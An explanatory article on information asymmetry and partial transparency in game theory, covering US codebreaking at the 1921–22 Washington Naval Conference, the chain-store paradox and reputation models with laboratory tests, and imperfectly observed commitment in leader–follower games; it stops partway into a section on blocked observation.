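# Knowing How the Other Side Will Respond: Information Asymmetry and Partial Transparency in Games

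## What one side can know about the other's responses

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Researchers use it to study price wars, auctions, arms control and computer programs that deal with other programs. Each party, called a player, does better if it knows how the others would respond to each move it might make. Usually it knows only part of this, and one side knows more than the other, an imbalance economists call information asymmetry. A player with partial knowledge may know another's fallback position, have an unclear view of its move, guess at its character or see a few lines of its code.

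### The Washington Naval Conference

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships at ruinous expense. Nine powers met in Washington from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922 to address this and the status of China, as Tadashi Nakatani recounts in 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a ten-year halt to the building of capital ships (the largest warships) and a fixed ratio of total tonnage, 10:10:6 for the United States, Britain and Japan. The Japanese navy had calculated that it needed at least 70 percent of an opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific, so the Japanese delegation asked for 10:7. American naval planners had reached much the same figure, so they wanted Japan below it.

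Hughes had the help of codebreakers. Herbert Yardley, a former State Department code clerk, ran a small secret bureau in New York that read Japanese diplomatic cables. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, an article from the US National Security Agency (NSA), singles out message number 700 from Tokyo to the delegation, dated 28 November 1921. Yardley's staff had it decoded and translated by 2 December. Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, sets out the instructions. The delegates were to avoid a clash with the Americans and the British, and they had four positions to work through in order:

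1. a ratio of 10:7;
2. a ratio of 10:6.5;
3. a ratio of 10:6, with Japan keeping the new battleship *Mutsu* in place of an older ship, and an agreement to freeze or reduce fortifications in the Pacific;
4. Hughes's original 10:6, which Tokyo wanted to avoid if possible.

Hughes held out for a 10:6 ratio and got it by 12 December. Yardley, a lifelong poker player, later compared the negotiation to stud poker, which he thought easy enough once a player has seen the other's "hole card", the one dealt face down.

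Historians disagree about how much the codebreaking mattered. According to the NSA article, Hughes only had to keep pressing, because he knew that Japan would give way. Markle thinks that writers on intelligence have given the codebreakers too much credit, and the dates support him. Hughes told the American ambassador in Tokyo on 27 November that he would stand by his original proposal, a day before the Japanese government sent message 700. The ambassador had already advised that Tokyo badly wanted an agreement and was unlikely to support its delegation in an extreme position. Newspapers carried a hint too, since the chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, told reporters on 17 November that 10:7 was an absolute necessity, but a few hours later that Japan wanted slightly more than 60 percent. Hughes quoted the milder remark in a telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador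 in Japan (Warren)*, that asked the ambassador to talk the Japanese government out of changing the ratio. Sadao Asada, in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), finds that Kato decided as soon as he heard Hughes's opening speech that Japan had to accept.

NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) takes a middle position, saying that some decrypts came too late to do more than confirm press reports, but that the decrypts did help the Americans bring Japan down to its minimum. This slightly overstates the result, because the settlement looks like the third position on Tokyo's list, not the fourth, which was its minimum. Japan kept the *Mutsu* and got a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam. Hughes conceded little by agreeing to the ban, since Congress was not going to pay for those fortifications anyway.

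Markle is probably right that the cable did not change Hughes's course, but that does not mean it was worth little. Holding firm carried some risk of wrecking the conference before 2 December and much less afterwards. Markle also grants that other cables would have changed his course, such as one revealing a Japanese plan to seize the Philippines and Guam. A source of information has value if something it might reveal would change the reader's decision, even if what it does reveal does not.

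The advantage depended on Japan not knowing about it. In a 1920 letter, Yardley warned that the Japanese might change their codes beyond recovery if they found out. The State Department closed his bureau in 1929, and in June 1931, out of work, he published the whole story as *The American Black Chamber*, which included a similar warning about foreign governments in general. The book sold 17,000 copies in the United States and almost twice as many in Japan, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Edward Snowden's Forgotten Predecessor*. That August, the communications department of the Japanese Foreign Ministry asked for 138 copies to send to embassies and legations, and the ministry soon began to replace its hand-worked codes with a cipher machine. In October, the US Navy reported that it could no longer readily follow the naval activity of "a foreign power", almost certainly Japan, and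 that reconstructing the new systems would take at least two years.

Yardley's biographer, David Kahn, doubts that the book did lasting harm. Times Higher Education's *Gambler, thief and rotter, but no traitor* reports his argument that Japan would have changed its codes anyway. Johnson (2004), in a review of Kahn's biography, *The Reader of Gentlemen's Mail*, adds that the book pushed Japan to adopt cipher machines some years early, which gave American codebreakers time to master them before the Second World War. Both claims can be true if the book only hastened a change that Japan would have made anyway. Johnson, a veteran codebreaker, still calls what Yardley did betrayal.

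### What a single number is worth

The useful part of message 700 was a single fact, the lowest terms the Japanese delegates would accept. A simple pricing problem shows how much such a fact can be worth.

A seller owns an object that cost nothing and makes one final offer to a buyer. The buyer values the object at v, which the seller does not know and which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 100. He buys if the price is no higher than v. He therefore accepts a price of p with probability 1 − p/100, and the seller earns p(1 − p/100) on average. The seller's average earnings are highest at p = 50, where they equal 25. The buyer's surplus is v minus the price if he buys and zero if he does not. At a price of 50 he buys half the time, and when he buys he values the object at 75 on average, so his average surplus is half of 25, or 12.5.

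If the seller knows v, she asks for v, or a cent less, and always sells. Her average earnings double to 50, and the buyer's average surplus falls from 12.5 to 0. Half of her extra 25 comes out of the buyer's surplus, and the other half comes from sales to buyers with values under 50, whom she had priced out when she didn't know v.

Suppose the seller learns only whether v is above or below 50. If it is above 50, her best price is still 50, and she always sells. If it is below 50, her best price is 25, and she sells half the time. She earns 31.25 on average, and the buyer's average surplus rises to about 15.6, because buyers with v above 50 pay the same price as before and those with v between 25 and 50 can now buy. In this example, at least, buyers are better off if the seller knows a little about them than if she knows nothing, and worst off if she knows everything.

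The seller benefits from knowing v because she makes the final offer. If the buyer made it instead, he would offer next to nothing, she would accept, and knowing v would not help her.

### Moves, responses and commitments

The buyer's rule, "yes up to v, no above it", is a **response function**, which specifies what a player would do for each move the other might make. Each of the buyer's answers is also a **best response**, the action that gives a player the highest payoff given what the other does.

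A payoff table is the usual way to set out a game in which both players choose at the same time. The most famous such game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is her best response either way, and the same is true for Bob. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get by cooperating. The pair of defections is a **Nash equilibrium**, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. A naval race has roughly the same structure, with building ships as defecting, and a treaty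 is one way out.

The argument for defecting assumes that Ann is an **opaque player**, one whose change of plan others cannot notice before they act, so she can switch from cooperating to defecting without changing Bob's choice. Under **partial transparency**, where others learn some but not all of a player's strategy before they act, her switch may cause Bob to switch too, which changes her expected payoff from defecting.

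Some games have no equilibrium in plain actions. Suppose Ann hides a coin heads up or tails up, Bob guesses which, and the loser pays the winner 1. Bob can exploit any predictable choice Ann makes, so she needs a **mixed strategy**, which chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. If she picks heads half the time, Bob breaks even on average whatever he does, and she loses nothing by announcing her probabilities. If she picks heads 60 percent of the time and Bob knows it, he can win an average of 0.2 per round by always guessing heads. If he can see the coin before guessing, he wins 1 every round, whatever probabilities she uses.

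Moving first can be an advantage too. Ann and Bob drive up to opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. If both go, they block each other and get 0. If both wait, they get 2 each. If one goes while the other waits, the one who goes gets 4 and the other gets 1. There are two equilibria in plain actions, one that favours Ann and one that favours Bob. Ann can bring about the one that favours her by **commitment**, which means binding herself to an action or a response function before the other side chooses. If Bob sees that she cannot stop, his best response is to wait. Ann is then the **leader**, the player who commits first, and Bob is the **follower**, who responds to what he sees of her commitment. If Bob does not see her commitment, it gives her no advantage, and they may block each other.

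A player can also commit to a whole response function. For example, a buyer who values an item at 70 might sign a binding contract never to pay more than 10. A seller who reads the contract asks for 10. The buyer wants the seller to know his responses because he has already changed them to his advantage.

### Types and signals

A player often does not know the other's payoffs. A player's **type** is the set of private characteristics, such as its preferences, that determine how it responds. In the pricing problem, the buyer's type is v. The Japanese delegation included two types of admiral. Kato Tomosaburo thought that avoiding war with America through diplomacy was the essence of national defence. His chief naval expert, Kato Kanji, thought that anything under 70 percent was a humiliation and a danger, and Asada describes how he went behind his chief's back to wire his dissent to the naval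 staff in Tokyo. Holding out for 10:6 was a good plan against Kato Tomosaburo, but it might well have ended the conference if the Japanese government had shared Kato Kanji's views.

A **signal** is an observable act or trait from which others infer a player's type or strategy. Talk is the easiest signal to send. Kato Tomosaburo said that 10:7 was an absolute necessity, but an admiral willing to accept less would have said the same. The Japanese government also steered newspapers towards the 10:7 demand to make it look like the will of the public, and Hughes could discount this because he was reading the cables about it. Signals that are easy to send can still be informative when the two sides want the same thing. Two friends who have lost each other in a station have good reason to believe each other's texts about where to meet.

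When interests conflict, a signal is credible only if sending it is more burdensome for one type than for another. Suppose a good machine breaks down 10 percent of the time, a bad one 60 percent, and a repair costs 100. A free-repair guarantee then costs the seller of the good machine 10 on average and the seller of the bad one 60. If buyers will pay 40 more for a machine with a guarantee, only the seller of the good machine gains by offering it. Buyers can therefore take the guarantee as evidence of quality, but they can't rely on a seller's word, since both sellers would say their machines are good.

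### Five kinds of knowledge

We can use these terms to order kinds of knowledge about another player from narrowest to broadest. The example is again a buyer who would pay up to 70.

| What one knows | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The action | He will accept today's offer of 50 | Whether he would have paid more |
| The probabilities of a mixed strategy | On half of all days, at random, he tries another shop first | What he will do today |
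| The response function | He accepts any price up to 70 | Why, and what he would do if the terms were new |
| The type | He can resell the object for 70 | Whether he works out his best response correctly |
| The whole decision procedure | The program that buys on his behalf | The result of any random draw inside it |

The order reflects how many situations each kind of knowledge covers, not how useful it is in any one of them. In the coin game, a glimpse of the coin helps more than a full understanding of Ann's mind, but only for one round. Knowing her type would also help to predict what she does in a different game.

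Message 700 belongs in the third row but covers only part of it, because it listed only what the delegates could concede if the Americans stood firm. A cable that Kato Tomosaburo sent home on 1 December is closer to the fourth. He told Tokyo that if the conference failed, a naval race would leave Japan with less than the 60 percent it was resisting. Anyone who read that could work out how Japan would respond to proposals that no one had yet made.

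The last row is hard to fill in for people, and easier for organisations with written rules and for software. Someone who has another agent's decision procedure can run or copy it to learn what the agent will do, which is called **simulation**. Computer scientists study the extreme case as a **program game**, in which each player submits a program that may receive information about the other's program. Simulation may cost money, in which case an investor, for example, has to decide whether the answer is worth the fee.

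### When knowledge hurts

For an ideal decision-maker acting alone, free information never does harm on average, because she can ignore it and do what she would have done without it. Picking the best action for each set of facts is at least as good on average as picking one action for all of them. In symbols, E[maxₐ u(a, s)] ≥ maxₐ E[u(a, s)], where u(a, s) is the payoff from action a when the facts are s.

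The proof assumes that the facts don't change when she learns about them, but another player's behavior can. Suppose a sealed box is equally likely to be empty or to hold something worth 100 to its owner and 120 to a buyer. Neither has looked inside. On average the box is worth 50 to the owner and 60 to the buyer, so they trade at 55 and each gains 5.

Now the owner looks inside, and the buyer knows she has looked. If he offers 55, she accepts only when the box is empty. To get a full box he would have to offer at least 100, but at that price she would sell him empty ones too, so he would be paying 100 for something worth 60 to him on average. He therefore makes no offer. The owner keeps a box worth 50 to her on average, and knowing what is in it has cost her 5. Ignoring what she saw does not help, because the buyer cannot tell that she is ignoring it.

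If the seller looks in secret, the buyer still pays 55. She sells the empty boxes, keeps the full ones and ends up with 77.5 on average. Hughes had this kind of secret knowledge in December 1921. A bargainer who can predict the other side's demand, and whose opponent knows this, may instead be in the position of a seller whose buyer knows she has looked.

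## An incumbent firm that may or may not fight new competitors

The owner of the sealed box lost money because the buyer knew that she had looked inside. An established firm can profit from the same kind of imbalance, because it knows whether it would start a price war against a new competitor and potential competitors don't. Their doubt may be enough to keep them away.

Many economists used to think that firms would not practise predation, which means cutting prices to drive out a rival. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) summarises their reasons. Predation costs the predator money, and a rival who knows that the low prices are temporary can wait for them to end. If the rival leaves, high prices will attract another one. The natural reply is that a firm fights one rival to frighten off the rest, but Reinhard Selten, a German game theorist, showed that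 this is surprisingly hard to defend.

### Selten's paradox

A chain store has branches in twenty towns. In each town one local business could open a competing shop, and the twenty businesses decide in turn, each knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If a business enters, the store can accommodate it by sharing the market or fight it with a price war. The payoffs below come from Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), which offered the best-known resolution of the chain-store paradox.

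| What happens in a town | Entrant's payoff | Store's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | a |
| It enters and the store accommodates | b | 0 |
| It enters and the store fights | b − 1 | −1 |

Here b is between 0 and 1, so an entrant makes money if the store accommodates it and loses money if the store fights. The value of a is above 1, so the store gains more by keeping out one entrant than it loses in a fight.

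With only one town, the game has two Nash equilibria. In one, the business enters and the store accommodates. In the other, the store plans to fight and the business stays out, so the store never has to fight. This second equilibrium depends on a threat that is not credible. Once the business is in, the store gets 0 by accommodating and −1 by fighting, so a business that expects the store to act in its own interest will enter.

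Selten (1978), in *The chain store paradox*, argued that having twenty towns does not change the outcome, even though one might expect an early fight to scare off later entrants. In the twentieth town there are no later entrants to deter, so the store accommodates and the business enters. In the nineteenth, a fight could benefit the store only by changing what happens in the twentieth, which it cannot do, so the store accommodates there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All twenty businesses enter, and the store earns 0 in total. Milgrom and Roberts point out the strange implication that a business that has watched the store fight everyone before it must still be certain that the store will not fight this time.

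In an earlier working paper with the same title, Selten (1974) called this a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning". He thought explaining how people behave would require a theory of limited rationality. In *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, Rosenthal (1981) proposed treating such a game as a decision problem for one player, who assigns a subjective probability to every later choice. A store that expects fighting to deter later entrants will then fight, but the theory does not determine those probabilities.

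### A small chance that the store is tough

Kreps and Wilson kept the players fully rational but dropped the assumption that entrants know the store's payoffs. In their model, the store is either weak or tough. A weak store has the payoffs in the table. A tough store, perhaps because its costs are unusual or its owner enjoys being tough, gets 0 from fighting and −1 from accommodating, so it always fights. The store knows its type, but the entrants know only the probability p that it is tough, which they revise as they watch what it does.

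Kreps and Wilson look for a sequential equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best response at every point in the game, given beliefs that are consistent with the strategies. This rules out empty threats. The solution is easiest to find by working backward from the last town. Here n is the number of towns left, including the current one.

With one town left, a weak store accommodates, so the entrant expects a payoff of b − p from entering and enters if p is below b.

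With two towns left, a weak store can lose 1 by fighting in the hope of gaining *a* from the last town. The last entrant will stay out only if *p* is at least *b* by then. If *p* is already that high, a weak store fights for certain. Both types then fight, so the last entrant learns nothing from a fight and *p* doesn't change, while accommodating would show that the store is weak.

If p is below b, the weak store can neither always fight nor never fight in equilibrium. If weak stores always fought, a fight would again reveal nothing and the last entrant would enter anyway, so the fight would be a waste. If weak stores never fought, a fight would prove that a store was tough, so every weak store would want to fight. The weak store must therefore use a mixed strategy, fighting with the probability that raises p to exactly b after a fight. The last entrant is then indifferent between entering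 and staying out, and it stays out with probability 1/a. This makes the weak store indifferent too, because a fight costs 1 and gains a with probability 1/a.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, makes the new p after a fight equal to the old p divided by the total probability of a fight. For the new p to equal b, the total probability of a fight must be p/b. The entrant with two towns left enters if p/b is less than b, which means p is less than b².

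The argument repeats for three towns, four towns and so on, and it gives these rules:

- An entrant with n towns left stays out if p is above bⁿ and enters if p is below it.
- A weak store with more than one town left fights for certain if p is at least bⁿ⁻¹. If p is lower, it fights with probability (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)p / ((1 − p)bⁿ⁻¹), which makes the total probability of a fight p/bⁿ⁻¹.
- After a fight, p rises to bⁿ⁻¹, or stays the same if it was already higher. After the store accommodates anyone, p falls to 0 for good. If nobody enters, p does not change.

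Since b is below 1, bⁿ shrinks quickly as n grows, so a tiny p is enough to deter entrants when many towns remain. Suppose b = 1/2, there are twenty towns, and the probability that the store is tough is one in a thousand.

| Entrant | Towns left | p | bⁿ | Chance of a fight if it enters | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | 1/1000 | 1/1,048,576 | 100% | Stays out |
| 10th | 11 | 1/1000 | 1/2048 | 100% | Stays out |
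| 11th | 10 | 1/1000 | 1/1024 | 51.2% | Stays out |
| 12th | 9 | 1/1000 | 1/512 | 25.6% | Enters |
| 13th, after a fight with the 12th | 8 | 1/256 | 1/256 | 50% | Indifferent |

The first eleven entrants stay out, though the decision is close for the eleventh. The twelfth enters, and a weak store accommodates it about three times in four, after which the other eight enter too. If the store fights, p jumps to 1/256 and the thirteenth entrant hesitates. A weak store earns 11a from the first eleven towns without fighting anyone, and nothing on average from the last nine. Selten's argument would have given it 0 overall. The first eleven entrants see no evidence of toughness and still think the store is almost certainly weak, but they stay out because they can work out that a weak store would fight.

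The number of towns at the end where entrants come in does not grow with the size of the chain. With a hundred towns, the first 91 entrants would stay out. Cutting the prior probability from one in a thousand to one in a million would lead entrants to come into the last nineteen towns instead of the last nine.

This equilibrium also requires that a fight never makes the store look weaker and that the store cares enough about the future. Without the first assumption, Kreps and Wilson can construct an equilibrium in which even a tough store accommodates the first of two entrants, because the second would take a fight as a sign of weakness. They reasonably doubt that this equilibrium is sensible. A store may also be too impatient to fight. If it values each town's profits at a fraction ρ of those from the town before, and ρ is less than 1/(a + 1), then even a monopoly in every later town would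 not repay the cost of one fight, so a weak store gives in at the first entry.

### When everyone knows that the store is weak

Milgrom and Roberts reached similar conclusions in a companion paper using a different model, in which fighting always costs the store money but the entrants think there is a small probability that it follows a simple rule of fighting everyone. They might suspect that the store has bound itself to fight, or that the chain is part of a larger contest they can't see. They might also doubt that the store is maximising anything, since firms are groups of people and groups don't always do so.

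They also calculate the maximum number of entrants that a store that always fights will meet. In one of their examples, every entrant has an alternative worth at least 75 percent of what it would earn by sharing the market, and it earns nothing if the store fights. It therefore enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 25 percent. By Bayes' rule, a fight then makes it at least four times as probable as before that the store always fights. If that probability starts at one in a thousand, it can quadruple only four times without passing 1, so the store meets at most four entrants, however many towns it has. The maximum is nine if the probability starts at one in a million and fourteen if it starts at one in a billion.

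Another example shows how little ignorance among entrants the store needs to deter them. There are two entrants, and fighting costs the store 0.2, sharing the market gives it 0 and a monopoly gives it 1. The store is weak, and the first entrant knows this. The second entrant may also know, or it may think there is an even chance that the store is a predator. The store considers these two cases equally likely. If the second entrant knows the store is weak, it will always enter. If it doesn't know, it will stay out unless it sees the store give way. Fighting the first entrant therefore gives the store a 0.5 chance of a monopoly against the second, for an average payoff of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, while accommodating gives it 0. The first entrant can work out that the store would fight, so it stays out.

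The first entrant still stays out when both entrants know that the store is weak. Selten's argument thus requires common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the store is weak, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Kreps and Wilson call this a very strong assumption for any real case.

Milgrom and Roberts concluded that antitrust authorities should not dismiss predation as irrational where a firm sells in several similar markets. They also expected price wars to be rare even where the threat of one shapes an industry, because the threat deters most entrants. This makes the theory hard to check against business history. One possible case they cite is the fierce coffee price wars between Maxwell House and Procter & Gamble when Procter & Gamble brought its Folger's brand to the eastern United States. They think these wars may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision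 not to enter New York City.

### The choice of types

Kreps and Wilson themselves raised the most serious objection to their result. They suspected that a theorist could get any outcome by choosing the entrants' small doubt cleverly enough, and they saw nothing in game theory to guide that choice.

The outcome depends on which type of store the entrants suspect they might face. Suppose they see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store shares the first town and fights in all the others. A weak store will then accommodate the first entrant, because fighting would reveal that it is weak, and the next ten entrants will stay out. If they instead suspect a store that never fights, a weak store gains nothing by imitating it, and Selten's argument holds as before.

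Suppose a long-lived player has a strategy to which it would most like to commit as a leader. For the chain store, this strategy is to fight every entrant. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) shows that if its opponents give any positive probability to a type that always plays this strategy, a sufficiently patient player earns at least almost as much in every Nash equilibrium as it would if it were committed. This guarantee holds even if other types are possible.

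The chain store with b = 1/2 shows why. A business enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most 1/2, so if the store fights, the probability that it is the always-fight type at least doubles. A probability that starts at one in a thousand can double at most nine times without exceeding 1. A store that fights every entrant therefore faces at most nine of them and earns at least 11a − 9 in twenty towns. In a thousand towns it earns at least 991a − 9, close to the 1000a it would earn if nobody doubted its commitment. In five towns the same calculation does not guarantee the store any profit.

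This answers the objection fairly well for a patient firm with a long future, provided that entrants have the right suspicion. It does not explain where that one-in-a-thousand suspicion comes from. Milgrom and Roberts suggested one way to restrict such suspicions, which is to allow only theories of the store's behaviour that the resulting behaviour does not contradict.

The guarantee also becomes less useful when the opponent has its own reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson studied the case where the store faces the same entrant repeatedly and the entrant may also be tough, meaning that it gains from entering even if the store fights. A weak entrant keeps entering to look tough, and a weak store keeps fighting for the same reason. Both lose money while each hopes the other will give in first. If a different business enters each time, it has little reason to bluff, since it will not be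 around to benefit.

Levine and Fudenberg add that their result needs modification when players move in turn, because different strategies can then look the same from outside. Until someone enters, a store that would fight looks the same as one that would not. This doesn't hurt the store, which wants nobody to enter. It does hurt an honest borrower, because lenders who refuse to lend never find out that the borrower would have repaid.

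### Reputation in the laboratory

The first well-known experiment on this theory was about lending. In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) had a borrower go through eight lending decisions in a row. Each time, the lender could lend or refuse, and the borrower could repay a loan or keep the money. Most borrowers earned more by keeping the money, but the experimenters gave a small, known share of them payoffs that made repaying better. Lenders could judge a borrower only by the record of earlier loans. This is the chain-store game with a reputation for repaying instead of fighting, and the equilibrium is similar. Borrowers who would rather keep the money should repay at first and default more often towards the end.

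After many repetitions, people played roughly this way, except that borrowers repaid more often and for longer than they should have. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this by assuming that lenders brought a "homemade" prior into the laboratory. The borrowers' behaviour was rational if lenders thought that an extra 17 percent of borrowers would prefer to repay, regardless of what the experimenters had told them.

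The homemade prior has not held up well. Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got much the same results with the same parameters. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour shifted systematically, but not in the direction the theory predicts. This was a demanding test, because in such equilibria each side's mixed strategy depends on the other side's payoffs. In the chain-store game, for instance, an indifferent entrant stays out with probability 1/a, where a is the store's payoff. Ochs and Neral also found that their own data implied a homemade prior inconsistent with the earlier estimate. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, tried various corrections to the standard equilibrium on data from several experiments. Some fitted a given experiment quite well, but the size of the correction needed varied between designs.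 This bears on the objection about types, because if a theorist has to choose a new set of suspicions for each experiment, the theory explains less than it appears to.

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested the chain-store game with one monopolist facing eight entrants in turn. In any single period, a weak monopolist did better by accommodating and a strong one by fighting. The experimenters found high levels of predation, with weak monopolists fighting all entrants in the early periods, even when there were no strong monopolists, the setting where Selten's argument should apply. They nevertheless rejected a number of the theory's predictions.

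In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) used the same payoffs to test whether people fight more when they face a longer series of entrants. A weak defender got 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 if it accommodated and 70 if it fought. Compared with accommodating, it lost 90 points by fighting and gained 140 by deterring one later entrant. Entrants knew that each defender had a one-in-three chance of being strong. Some groups at Princeton played with four entrants and others with eight, and everyone played the whole series four times.

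The theory predicts that with eight entrants, the first three will stay out, because a weak defender is certain to fight them. With four, it predicts that about 36 percent will enter in each period if the defender has not yet backed down. But more than 80 percent of first entrants entered in the four-entrant game, and most did in the eight-entrant game. Most weak defenders gave in to the first entrant in both games. Contrary to the theory, weak defenders facing eight entrants were 24 percentage points less likely to fight at the start than those facing four. Even in the fourth series, those facing eight backed down against the first entrant about half the time.

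Reputations formed, but later than they should have. Entrants who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge it, and from the third period on, a defender that had never backed down deterred many entrants. Weak defenders kept fighting until the second-to-last period, well after it had stopped being worthwhile. A simple taste for fighting can't explain this, because in a follow-up without repeated play, weak defenders chose to fight only 8 percent of the time.

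Tingley and Walter trace much of the gap between theory and behavior to differences between people. Some defenders took the 160 points every time and advised others to do the same, apparently without considering later entrants. Others almost always fought. One participant, explaining why a weak defender should give in only at the end, wrote that by then "no one's going to see the results of your action". If so many defenders give in immediately, entering early is a reasonable gamble, so the first entrants may have predicted their opponents' behavior better than the theory did.

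None of these experiments involved setting a price. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) think that Jung and colleagues' design is so extremely simplified that economists can learn very little from it about real markets, and that economists still lack an experiment that reliably produces predatory pricing. Edlin, Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Hunting Unicorns*, came closer to a market by letting the incumbent cut its price after a competitor entered. The threat of price cuts discouraged entry and let incumbents charge monopoly prices. But the cuts left prices above cost, so they were less of a sacrifice than the fights in Selten's game, and incumbents needed less of a reputation to make the threat believable.

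## A first mover whose move is seen imperfectly

The businesses facing the chain store saw every fight clearly and were unsure only about the store's type. In other games, everyone knows the payoffs, but a firm cannot reliably show a rival what it has done. Heinrich von Stackelberg showed in 1934 that a firm can profit by committing to a large output before its competitor chooses, because the competitor then cuts back. Thomas Schelling added in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the other side has to learn of the commitment reliably. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) showed that even slight noise in what the second mover sees eliminates the first mover's advantage.

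### One wrong report in a hundred

In Bagwell's example, a leader and a follower each choose between two actions, S (for Stackelberg) and C (for Cournot, the French economist who studied firms that choose output at the same time). One can think of the leader's S as a large output and the follower's S as the small output that is the best reply to it. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
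|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both choose at once, the leader plays C, which gives it 1 more than S whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is always to match the leader, so both play C and each get 4. If the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, the leader gets 5 from S and 4 from C. It plays S, which raises its own payoff by 1 and lowers the follower's by 2. The follower would do better if it couldn't see the move and the leader knew this.

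Now suppose the follower gets a report of the move that is wrong with a small probability e, say 1 percent. The leader can no longer play S for certain in equilibrium. If it did, the follower would be sure of S before any report arrived and would treat a report of C as an error, because an unlikely error is still more likely than a move the leader never makes. The follower would therefore play S whatever the report, and the leader could switch to C and get 6 instead of 5.

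If the leader plays C for certain, the follower again ignores the report and plays C, and the leader can do no better. Whether e is 1 percent or one in a billion, this is the only equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomising), and it is the same as if there were no report.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If the leader plays S with probability q, then after a report of C, the probability that it played S is qe / (qe + (1 − q)(1 − e)). When q is 1, this equals 1 for any e above zero.

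If the follower always trusted the report, the leader would average 5 − 2e from S and 4 + 2e from C, and would prefer S as long as e was below 1/4. But against a leader who always plays S, a trusting follower loses 1 each time the report is wrong, or 0.01 on average if e is 1 percent. The follower would ignore the report to avoid even this small loss, and the leader's whole advantage would disappear.

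### A slightly unpredictable leader

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out mixed strategies. The follower ignores the report only because it is certain of the leader's plan, so a leader that is a little unpredictable gives it a reason to pay attention.

The follower wants to match the leader's move, and its payoffs make it indifferent when the leader is equally likely to have played S or C. After a report of C, this happens when qe = (1 − q)(1 − e), which gives q = 1 − e. The leader therefore plays C with probability e, which is also the probability that the report is wrong, so a report of C is equally likely to be right or wrong. After a report of S, the leader almost certainly played S, so the follower plays S too.

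The leader mixes only if it is also indifferent between S and C. Suppose the follower plays S with probability r after a report of C. Choosing C over S gains the leader 1 but lowers the chance that the follower plays S by (1 − 2e)(1 − r), and the leader loses twice that amount. The two effects balance when r = (1 − 4e)/(2 − 4e), which is just under a half for small e. The leader's average payoff is then 5 − e/(1 − 2e), which approaches 5 as e shrinks.

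There is also a mixed equilibrium in which the leader plays S only with probability e. With e at 1 percent, the game has these three equilibria:

| Leader plays S | Follower plays S after a report of S | Follower plays S after a report of C | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | Never | 4 | 4 |
| 1% of the time | 51% | Never | 4.01 | 3.97 |
| 99% of the time | Always | 49% | 4.99 | 2.01 |

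Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria for other levels of accuracy and found that the one in the last row exists as long as the report is right at least three-quarters of the time.

The choice between these equilibria depends on what the follower expects before the report arrives. The leader does best in the last row and the follower in the first. The pure equilibrium has the advantage that each side strictly prefers its own action, whereas in the last row the leader has no positive reason to hit exactly 99 percent. Van Damme and Hurkens nevertheless built on earlier work by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten to develop a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the last row, which they call the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. Their result covers Bagwell's whole class of games but carries over only partly to games with more players. Güth,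 Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) showed in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that, in those games, at least one equilibrium outcome of the game without noise approximately survives when a little noise is added, unless the payoffs contain coincidental ties.

Letting the leader make mistakes settles the matter more naturally. Suppose that, whichever action it plans, the leader takes the other with probability t. If t is larger than e, a report of C is more likely to be true than false even when the leader planned S, so the follower should trust every report. The leader then does best by planning S, and this is the only equilibrium. With t at 2 percent and e at 1 percent, the leader's average payoff is 4.96.

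The pure-strategy result therefore requires a follower who is more certain of the leader's plan than of what it observes. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that this is rarely true outside a model. A real follower has some doubt about the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs, so it can learn from observing the leader's move. Commitment can then benefit the leader, and as in the chain-store game, a small doubt about the other player is enough to change the outcome.

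### A view that is sometimes blocked

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyze a game with another kind of noise, in which the follower sees the leader's move perfectly with probability p and otherwise sees nothing. Only the follower knows whether it saw the move.

| | Follower plays C | Follower plays F |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| **Leader plays L** | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

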